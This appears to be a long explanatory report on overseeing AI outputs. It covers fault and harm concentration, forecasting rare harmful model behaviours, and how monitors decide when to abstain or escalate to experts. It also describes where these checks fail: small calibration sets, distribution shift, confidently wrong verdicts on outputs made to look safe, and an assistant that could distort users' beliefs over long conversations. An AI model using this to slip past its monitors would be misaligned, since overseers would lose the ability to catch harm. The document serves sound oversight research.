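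Faults in software are also concentrated, though less extremely. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, compared three studies of faults in the modules, or separate parts, of telecommunications software. The 20% of modules with the most faults contained 60–80% of the faults found before release but only 23–39% of the code. The worst 10% contained 39–100% of the faults found after release.

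Concentration doesn't require a heavy tail. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found that 16% of the modules in a set of software projects contained all the known faults, but that the distribution of faults per module fell off roughly exponentially. This may be better for dividing oversight, because there is a small group to examine and no extreme case within it dominates the total.

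A reviewer who knows that faults are concentrated still doesn't know where they will be. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found that a module's size was a poor predictor of its faults, and that the evidence on its past record was mixed. In their own data, the correlation between a module's faults before and after release ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across five releases. In the earliest of the three studies, 93% of the pre-release faults in one release, and 77% in the other, were in modules that had no faults after release. Reviewers who concentrated on the modules with the worst records would have looked mostly in the wrong places. These studies also count every fault equally, so they don't show where the harm is concentrated.

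### Severity in AI incidents

The largest set of severity ratings for AI incidents comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate reported incidents on several kinds of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 of these incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5.

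Those figures are consistent with a small dangerous group, but they can't show how much of the harm that group causes. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than the next, so a catastrophic incident could be a hundred or a million times as harmful as a negligible one.

Giudici and colleagues also calculate an index of concentration, which measures how unevenly incidents fall across the five severity levels. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, because nearly all the incidents caused almost none. The formula gives almost exactly this score when every incident has the same rating. A high score doesn't mean that a few incidents cause most of the harm or, as Giudici and colleagues warn, that the harm is more severe.

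The ratings are also uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the reviewers were reading reports of harm that had already happened, while a router that sorts by stakes has to estimate the harm in advance.

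The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns of sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. People are probably more likely to report a dramatic failure than a slightly misleading answer, so the reports may miss most of the small harms and overstate the share of failures that are severe. The ratings also don't show how hard each failure would have been to spot beforehand, and an overseer would need to know that to test whether the outputs that are hard to judge are also the dangerous ones.

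### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers can look for the dangerous group before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes a model do something harmful, such as explain how to make chlorine gas. A developer who tests 1,000 queries can measure the highest elicitation probability among them. But the deployed model may receive 100,000 queries, and at least one will probably exceed that maximum.

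Their method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities from the test and converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should follow a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−4), the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.7) for 10,000 queries and about 10^(−1.8), or one in 60, for 100,000.

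Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a forecast that assumed a log-normal distribution. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, so the shape of the tail matters in practice. The forecasts assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test, but real attackers may deliberately send different ones.

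The total risk can be high even when no query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A router that used only the queries would have no basis for escalating any of them, although a check on the outputs might still detect the harmful one easily.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how common these low probabilities are. They gave small open models 313 openly harmful requests, without wording meant to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 varied responses to each, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

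Generating enough responses to measure rare harms takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model to make harmful responses more likely, sample from it, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. This gives similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so testing one version of a request is a poor guide to how the model will handle others.

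### Harm spread across many outputs

In other cases no single output does enough harm to justify a review. Suppose an AI system gives 10,000 pieces of slightly poor research advice, and each wastes six minutes of a researcher's time, for a total of 1,000 hours. At $50 an hour, each piece of advice does $5 of harm, a tenth of what an expert review costs. An expert might not object to any of them anyway, since slightly poor advice can still be reasonable.

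Gooen's argument is about catastrophic risk, so wasted hours alone don't count against it. Errors in advice about the safety of a powerful AI system would, because thousands of small ones might together leave a serious danger undetected.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found both rare and gradual harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 50,000 such cases a day, far too many for experts to review.

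Some of the potential harm built up over a conversation. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the users appeared to send them almost unchanged. Checking one message at a time would probably turn up nothing wrong. User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms more often than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they usually couldn't see what users did afterwards.

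An overseer can detect thinly spread harm by measuring many outputs together. For the research advice, experts could grade random answers from the current system and an earlier one without knowing which system wrote each answer. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the share of good answers from 80% to 70% takes about 300 graded answers from each system, or six days' work for the invented company's experts. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500 from each, or 130 days' work. For declines that small, the company would need a measure that takes less of the experts' time, such as how often experiments succeed after researchers follow the advice.

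## When can a cheap check's verdict be trusted?

A check doesn't have to give a verdict on every output. It can abstain when its confidence is low and leave those cases to the next tier, which is known as selective prediction. C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, published the standard rule for when to abstain in 1970. Suppose a verdict has a chance e of being wrong, a wrong verdict costs L, and abstaining costs c. Then

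expected cost of trusting the verdict = e·L

expected cost of abstaining = c

so the check should abstain whenever e·L > c, or e > c/L.

If an expert review costs $50, the check should abstain on the $1 million deletion described earlier whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.005%. It should never abstain on the $10 hobby project advice, however unsure it is.

The two kinds of wrong verdict usually have different costs. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built a system that checks scientific claims, and they treat endorsing an unsupported claim as worse than rejecting a sound one. They assign no penalty to abstaining, but under Chow's rule a check with no such penalty would abstain whenever it had any doubt. An overseer who pays for reviews needs a price for each kind of error and for a review. Suppose that letting a bad output through costs $10,000,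 blocking a good one costs $200 and a review costs $50. If the chance that an output is bad is q, passing it costs $10,000·q on average and blocking it costs $200·(1 − q). Review is the cheapest option when q is between 0.5% and 75%. The check should pass the output below that range and block it above.

This assumes that the expert always gets the case right and that someone knows the true chance of error, but a check gives only a confidence score. Whether the next judge does any better is a separate question.

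### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of outputs on which a check gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and should lower selective risk if more confident verdicts are more often correct. Here are ten invented verdicts, sorted by confidence.

| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage if the threshold is set here | Selective risk |
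|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The last two columns trace the risk-coverage curve. An overseer who tolerates a 10% error rate can accept only the three most confident verdicts, because the fourth is wrong and pushes the error rate of every larger selection above 10%. Without that mistake, the overseer could also have accepted the next three correct verdicts.

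The area under the curve summarizes how well the scores sort right verdicts from wrong ones. Here it is the average of the last column, about 15%. It would be 6% if the three wrong verdicts had the lowest scores, and about 30% if the scores were unrelated to the errors. Another common summary, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table, the right verdict has the higher score in 16 of the 21 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76.

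A check can be well calibrated without sorting its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If the check had assigned 70% confidence to all ten verdicts, it would have been perfectly calibrated, since seven are right, but no confidence threshold could have separated those seven from the other three.

Error rates are comparable only at the same coverage, the share of questions a model answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

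### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold of 0.95 gives no errors in the table, but three cases are far too few to rely on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a set limit. The checks in that paper were language models that judged which of two responses was better. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with the human label, or with the majority label where several people had labelled the pair.

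The method needs a calibration set, usually 500 cases that people have already labelled. For a given threshold, let n be the number of these cases that the judge would accept and k the number on which it disagrees with people. The observed rate k/n might be low by luck, so Jung and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the true rate:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

This bound is the highest disagreement rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur with probability δ. If δ is 0.1, the bound is too low for at most one calibration set in ten. With a 10% limit and 100 accepted cases, five disagreements give a bound of about 9%, so the threshold passes. Six give a bound just over 10%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is 6%.

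Testing many thresholds also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Among a hundred bad thresholds, a few will probably pass. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing, which starts at the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step until a test fails, and uses the last threshold that passed. The procedure can end on a threshold that is too lax only if it passed the first one whose true rate was over the limit, and the chance of that is at most δ. The overseer therefore doesn't need stronger evidence at each step to make up for testing many thresholds.

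The models in these experiments are now very old, so the results are mainly useful as a test of the method. One dataset was TL;DR, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the target was 90% agreement with their choices. Mistral-7B judged first, and GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 took the cases on which the cheaper judge wasn't confident enough. Together they gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% guaranteed by setting δ = 0.1. Jung and colleagues also tried GPT-4 alone, using the lowest threshold that had met the target on the calibration set, with no allowance for chance variation in that set. This covered 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The two methods used different judges as well as different thresholds, but the gain in reliability seems to have reduced coverage very little.

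On ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the method judged 79.1% of cases and agreed with people on just over 80% of those. The two cheaper models handled 88.1% of the cases judged. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time.

90% agreement is a modest standard for oversight, and stricter standards can greatly reduce coverage, the share of cases the judge decides rather than abstains on. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used a similar method on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, coverage was 54% under a 10% error limit and 7% under a 5% limit. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 25% to 2%. Some of those errors may be cases without a clear right answer. When Jung and colleagues collected several labels for each ChatArena case, people agreed with one another 90% of the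 time on cases the judges had decided and 82% on cases where the judges had abstained.

*SCOPE* also gives a weaker guarantee. Its limit holds on average over all possible calibration sets, whereas the limit in *Trust or Escalate*, at δ = 0.1, holds for at least 90% of them individually. With a 10% limit, *SCOPE* allows nine errors in 100 accepted calibration cases, while *Trust or Escalate* allows five. *SCOPE*'s selective risk averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% over 1,000 splits, so close to the limit that some splits must have exceeded it. A company that calibrates once and relies on the result for months would do better with the stronger guarantee.

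Later work widened the range of tasks. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge search the web for evidence and abstain only if it is still uncertain. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from two responses to between five and twenty. An overseer would face this version of the problem when asking which of an agent's twenty actions caused a failure.

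With more candidates, the judge has to spread its probability over all of them, and high confidence becomes a poorer sign of agreement with people. For one large judge on TL;DR, Li and colleagues compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. This happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty, while useless scores would give 50%. Their solution has two stages. They first use calibration cases to find how many of the judge's top-ranked responses a shortlist needs to include the human favourite at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks from the shortlist if its preferred response leads the others by a wide enough margin, and abstains otherwise. If its pick is right at least 90% of the time when the favourite is on the shortlist, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

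With ten candidates and the strongest judge, the two-stage method met the 81% target in 95–97% of splits and covered 64–72% of cases. The one-stage method with the same kind of score met it in 72–79% of splits and covered 50–58% of cases. The multiplication assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the favourite more often when the judge is confident. Li and colleagues support this assumption with data but can't prove it. It is also unclear why the one-stage method missed the target so often. Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so badly ordered scores should reduce its coverage without breaking its guarantee. Perhaps Li and colleagues implemented it differently. A stricter implementation would have covered even fewer cases, so the two-stage method's gain in coverage probably holds either way.

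### Where the confidence score comes from

A poor score mostly reduces the number of cases the cheap check can decide, so more go up to the next tier. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the available scores are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

Token probability is the confidence measure that takes the least compute. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, so the probability it gives to "A" when it names response A as the better one can serve as its confidence. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked to rate its confidence. Agreement among samples is how often the model reaches the same verdict when it judges a case several times.

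Jung and colleagues introduced simulated annotators, a refinement of agreement. The judge sees each case five times, each time after five examples of one annotator's preferences, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning verdict. Badshah and colleagues instead show the judge both responses in both orders and average the probabilities. If a judge prefers a response with 95% probability when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%. This low confidence is appropriate because the verdict depends mostly on the order.

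| Source of confidence | AUROC, GPT-4 on AlpacaEval (Jung and colleagues) | AUROC, Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench (Badshah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Token probability | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Agreement between the two orders | not tested | 0.68 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Token probability averaged over both orders | not tested | 0.78 |

Stated confidence is the worst choice here. In *SCOPE*, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 for all four judges on all three main benchmarks, so it was no better than chance at picking out their errors. Yet with the Llama judge it was also the best calibrated of the four scores tested, so choosing by calibration alone would have selected a score that couldn't separate correct verdicts from errors. A judge could produce both results by reporting about 80% confidence every time and being right about 80% of the time.

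The two papers report opposite results for simulated annotators. Simulated annotators beat token probability with every judge that Jung and colleagues tried, but in *SCOPE* they sorted errors worse than token probability in all six comparisons. It is also unclear whether the gains come from simulating people. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, GPT-4's AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.71, so most of the gain on that dataset came from asking the question in five different ways. On TL;DR, the random labels gave almost no gain in sorting. An overseer has to test these scores on the judge and cases they will be used for.

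Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's models provided none and OpenAI's reasoning models hid them when reasoning was on. When judges wrote their verdicts in a fixed data format, as automated systems usually require, more than 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999, so a threshold could hardly separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones.

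Their alternative uses the judge's written reasoning. The judge splits a text into claims and checks each one against a source document. A small statistical model then predicts whether the verdict is correct, based on how many of the judge's steps agree with it, how one-sided the claims are, and whether the quoted passages appear in the source. The idea is that a judge that gets a case wrong has often contradicted itself. On three public benchmarks, this method's AUROC was 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91, while token probability scored between 0.37 and 0.52.

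Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, also tested the method on three of the company's own checks of AI-written text. Sending 18–23% of verdicts to people would have caught 71–88% of the judge's errors. They picked the thresholds that worked best on this data, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse. The method failed on a check for overpromising, where its AUROC with an earlier judge was 0.46. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's less structured reasoning on such checks, which gives the method less to work with.

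Another approach is to train a separate model to do the sorting. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains it on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and penalizes the model whenever it assigns higher confidence to the case where the judge disagreed.

### Training a model to abstain

All these methods leave the judge as it is and apply a threshold afterwards. A developer could instead train the model to abstain. TruthRL, one such method, gives a model a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

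Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with simple thresholds on three small models and three sets of factual questions, always at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). With TruthRL, 26.9% of the models' answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the original models with a threshold on semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning.

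But the trained models were no better at choosing which answers to withhold. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the thresholds. The whole advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which any good training might achieve. So Zhang and colleagues trained the same models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The error rate was 26.0%. Across three versions of TruthRL, this method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average, so the two approaches performed about equally.

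The stronger argument for thresholds is that they let a company control how often a model abstains. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with quite different rewards for abstaining, and its coverage changed by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A company whose experts are on holiday can lower a threshold the same day, but it can't easily retrain a model to abstain less.

Training does have an advantage when a model must decide whether to attempt a problem before working on it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to either attempt a problem or hand it to a stronger system, without first trying to solve it. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement among five complete answers scored 0.78 and token probability 0.76, so the trained decision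 was about as good and needed no answers. But a version trained to imitate correct decisions kept only 13% of its original ability to solve the problems, while one trained by trial and reward kept all of it.

Both studies used models that answer questions, and judging another system's outputs may be different. Their models were also much smaller than current frontier models.

### When the average hides a bad group

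A guarantee on selective risk limits the average error rate over accepted cases, and it counts every error equally. Suppose a check accepts 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are deletions. If it is wrong on half of the deletions and 3% of everything else, its selective risk is 3.5%. That is well within a 10% limit, even though 50 wrong verdicts on deletions go through.

The problem is worse when harm is rare. At the invented company, where 20 outputs in 100,000 are harmful, a check that called every output harmless would have a selective risk of 0.02% at full coverage. It would pass every test described so far while missing every harmful output. A limit on selective risk makes sense for comparing two summaries, where either could be better, but an overseer needs a limit on the error rate among the harmful outputs.

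The guarantee also applies only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some models, tested on responses from others, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. But in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold with one prompt, then switched to one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and selective risk rose from 7% to 20%, against a limit of 10%. Recalibrating brought the risk back to 7%, but coverage was then only 36%. Neither experiment involved anyone trying to fool the check, which is a further problem because the check can make confident errors on outputs made to look safe.

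Salem and colleagues also changed only the mix of cases. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. The error rate of the model Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials with a single threshold, and in none with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect, but the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials when they used another model's confidence instead.

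Their full method arranges the groups in a tree, for example all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. Each group gets its own threshold, calculated with the same binomial bound. A case goes to its most specific group first. If that group has no valid threshold, or the case fails it, the case moves to a broader group. The method divides δ by the number of groups so that all the limits hold at once.

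This brought violations to zero in 500 trials for two of three models, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. The third model had poor confidence scores and answered only 8% of questions. On a harder benchmark with 57 subjects, the models abstained on nearly every question.

### How much data a rare group needs

Much of the difficulty is a shortage of labelled cases. If a check makes no errors at all on n cases from a group, the upper bound on its error rate there is 1 − δ^(1/n). To bring that below a limit α, it needs

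n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Certifying a threshold at a 10% limit and δ = 0.05 needs at least 29 labelled cases. Salem and colleagues saw this when they moved a model to a new set of questions. They couldn't certify any threshold with 25 labelled cases from the new set, but they reached 28% coverage with 50 and 70% with 500.

Dividing δ among 100 groups raises the minimum for each group only from 29 cases to 73. A rare group adds much more labeling work, because someone who draws cases at random has to label many others before finding enough from that group.

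| Group's share of accepted cases | Random cases to label for a 10% limit | Random cases to label for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 2,990 |
| 1% | 2,900 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 | 299,000 |

These are averages for a single group with δ = 0.05. They assume the check makes no errors on that group, and any error raises the requirement.

An overseer who can recognize the group in advance can avoid most of this cost. The company could pull 29 accepted deletions from its logs and have experts review them for $1,450. But a 10% limit is far too loose for deletions that might cost $1 million. Under Chow's rule, the acceptable chance of error was 0.005%. Certifying that would require experts to review about 60,000 deletions and find no errors, which would cost $3 million. Unless the company makes a very large number of deletions, having an expert approve each one would be cheaper.

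Nobody can filter the logs for harmful outputs in general, because recognizing them is the check's job. To show that the check misses no more than 10% of them, the company would need at least 29 harmful outputs, and the check would have to have caught them all. If 0.02% of outputs are harmful, experts would have to review about 145,000 random outputs to find that many, which would cost $7.25 million and take four years. The company could write 29 harmful outputs itself and test the check on them in an afternoon, but the guarantee would then cover only the kinds of harm its staff had thought of.

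## When is a case worth handing to a stronger judge?

Chow's rule, which compares the expected cost of an error with the price of a review, assumes that the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, and if the expert would also be guessing, the company pays $50 without getting a more reliable answer.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs $1,000 and an expert review costs $50. Here are three invented cases.

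| Case | Check is right | Expert is right | Errors avoided, in dollars | Gain after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine password reset | 95% | 97% | $20 | −$30 |
| A change to a database query | 75% | 98% | $230 | +$180 |
| A forecast of whether customers will like a new feature | 52% | 53% | $10 | −$40 |

Only the database query is worth an expert's review. The forecast is the worst of the three cases to send, because the expert can hardly predict customers' tastes either. But the check is least confident about the forecast, so any confidence threshold that sends the query to the expert also sends the forecast.

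If the company doesn't send the forecast to the expert, it could still block the output or wait for more information instead of trusting the check's verdict. It should do so if it would lose less that way than by acting on a guess no better than chance.

### The optimal rule

For an output x, let p_check(x) be the chance that the check's verdict is right and p_expert(x) the chance that the expert's would be. A wrong verdict costs L and a review costs c, as before. Then

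expected cost of keeping the case = (1 − p_check(x))·L

expected cost of deferring it = (1 − p_expert(x))·L + c

and deferring is cheaper whenever

(p_expert(x) − p_check(x))·L > c.

The proof is essentially that the company can decide about each output separately, so making the cheaper choice every time gives the lowest total cost. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives this proof for two models with L set to 1. It generalizes a result from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), which covers the case where asking is free. Setting p_expert to 1 gives Chow's rule.

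The loss from wrongly deferring or keeping a case is the difference between the two sides of the inequality. That difference is small near the boundary, so rough estimates are good enough there. Precision matters only where a review would save or waste a lot.

High stakes can justify a review that barely improves accuracy. Suppose the check is 99% sure that deleting a storage volume is safe, and an expert would be right 99.5% of the time. If a wrong deletion could lose $1 million, a $50 review saves $5,000 on average. But if the expert can't see what is stored on the volume, the review may save nothing. Giving the expert access to that information would then help more than sending more deletions for review.

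### When a confidence threshold is good enough

The rule requires an estimate of p_expert before anyone asks the expert, and this estimate is harder to get than the check's own confidence. Sometimes it is unnecessary. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the check's true chance of being right is optimal if ranking cases by that chance gives the same order as ranking them by p_check − p_expert. The simplest example is an expert who is equally reliable on every case.

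A threshold still works if the expert also does worse on hard cases, as long as the expert's accuracy falls more slowly than the check's. If the check's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% while the expert's drops from 98% to 85%, the benefit of asking the expert rises from 3 points to 25. The threshold fails when the expert's accuracy falls faster, as it did in the forecast.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three conditions in which this happens or the confidence score itself is misleading. They tested each condition with pairs of image classifiers, where a small model could defer to a larger one.

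Confidence thresholds can work less well when the stronger judge is a specialist. In one experiment, the small model had learned all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the larger model had trained on all the pictures in 119 dog categories plus a fraction of the rest. When that fraction was 100%, thresholds did about as well as rules that took the larger model into account. At 4% or 2%, they did clearly worse because they kept sending the larger model pictures that weren't of dogs. A company would have the same problem if it sent every doubtful output to a security expert, including those about tax.

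Noisy labels can also send cases to a stronger judge that can't help. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Neither the small model nor the larger one could do better than chance on those categories, but pictures from them were still passed to the larger model because the small one had low confidence. Oversight has a similar problem. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues described earlier, people agreed with one another less often on the cases where automated judges had abstained, so some of those cases probably had no clear answer for an expert to find.

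The third is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Here, 50 or 75 of the 100 categories had 50 training pictures each and the others had 500 each, but the test contained all categories equally. The larger model did better on the rare categories, so those pictures were worth deferring to it, but the small model's confidence was a poor way to identify them.

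### Predicting where the expert will do better

In all three settings, a rule that learned from both models' past results beat the threshold. To build such a rule, Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on labelled cases and record +1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the smaller was, and 0 otherwise. A tiny neural network then learns to predict this number from the smaller model's output, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds c. Deciding whether to defer requires no call to the larger model.

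The network trained on 5,000 held-out pictures for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet, but it still sometimes overfitted, learning chance patterns in its training cases. This happened when the dog specialist had also trained on 8% of the other pictures, which made the specialist's errors harder to predict. If nothing in the check's output indicates where the expert will fail, the best prediction of p_expert is its average, and the learned rule becomes a confidence threshold again.

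Comparing the two judges' confidence is an unsafe way to decide which one should handle a case. A specialist model trained only on dogs was often highly confident about pictures of other things, so this rule could send it pictures it was bound to get wrong. The comparison also requires running the stronger judge on every case, which defeats the purpose of using the weaker one first.

These experiments all used image classifiers that are now old and small. The derivation applies to any pair of judges, but the loss from using a threshold in practice depends on how unevenly the expert's skill is spread, and a company has to measure that for its own experts.

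### Training the check around the expert

So far the check has been fixed. Learning to defer trains the check and the deferral rule together, so that the check can be fitted to the cases the expert won't handle. This is most useful when the check has limited capacity or little training data. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, joint training gave 70.1% accuracy, counting the final verdicts of both the check and the expert. A method that trained two separate models and used the verdict of whichever judge seemed more likely to be right gave 62.3%.

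Let h(x) be the check's verdict, m the expert's, y the right answer, and r(x) the deferral decision, with 1 meaning "ask the expert". The system loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 1} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is just the share of cases in which whoever decided was wrong.

Neural networks learn by making small changes that reduce a loss, but a small change usually leaves every verdict the same, so a loss based only on verdicts doesn't show which changes would help. The problem is hard even for very simple models. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) considers a check and a deferral rule that each separate cases with a flat boundary. It proves that even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair noticeably better than coin-flipping, unless NP and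 RP, two classes of computational problems, are the same, which most theorists doubt. Without deferral, a perfect flat boundary is easy to find if one exists.

Developers therefore minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class that the model can choose. If there are two verdicts, good and bad, the model produces three scores, which the usual softmax formula turns into positive numbers s_good, s_bad and s_defer that add up to one. The loss for a training case is

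−log s_y − 1{m = y}·log s_defer.

The first term is the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high score for the right answer. The second term rewards a high score for deferring, but only on cases the expert got right. The system then takes whichever option scores highest.

For example, suppose a kind of case is good 60% of the time and bad 40% of the time, and the expert judges it correctly 80% of the time. The scores for "good", "bad" and "defer" that minimize the average loss are proportional to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. Deferring has the highest score, as it should, because the expert is right 80% of the time and the check's best guess is right only 60% of the time. If the expert were right only half the time, the scores would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the check would keep the case.

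### What the guarantees promise

A surrogate is useful only if minimizing it also produces good decisions, and researchers have studied two versions of that promise.

A surrogate loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing it leads to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. The 2020 loss has this property. But real models are limited, and the property may be little help if no available model can reach the optimal rule.

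Realizable consistency means that if a limited class of models includes a check and a deferral rule that together make no errors, minimizing the surrogate loss will find such a pair. Neither property implies the other, and neither covers the usual case, where the model is limited, data are scarce and some errors are unavoidable.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the 2020 loss lacks realizable consistency. When the expert is right, that loss still penalizes the model for a low score on the correct answer, even if the model defers. A limited model then spends capacity on cases it should leave alone. Their replacement is

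−2·log( s_y + 1{m = y}·s_defer ).

When the expert is right, the new loss gives full credit for either answering correctly or deferring. On artificial data where an error-free pair of classifier and deferral rule existed, it reached 97.9% system accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the old loss. The researchers proved that the new loss is realizable-consistent but couldn't tell whether it is also Bayes-consistent.

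In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that a loss function for learning to defer can be both realizable H-consistent and Bayes-consistent when deferring is penalized only for the expert's errors. They also found a related loss that keeps both properties when deferring also carries a penalty for consulting the expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended both properties to deferral among several experts.

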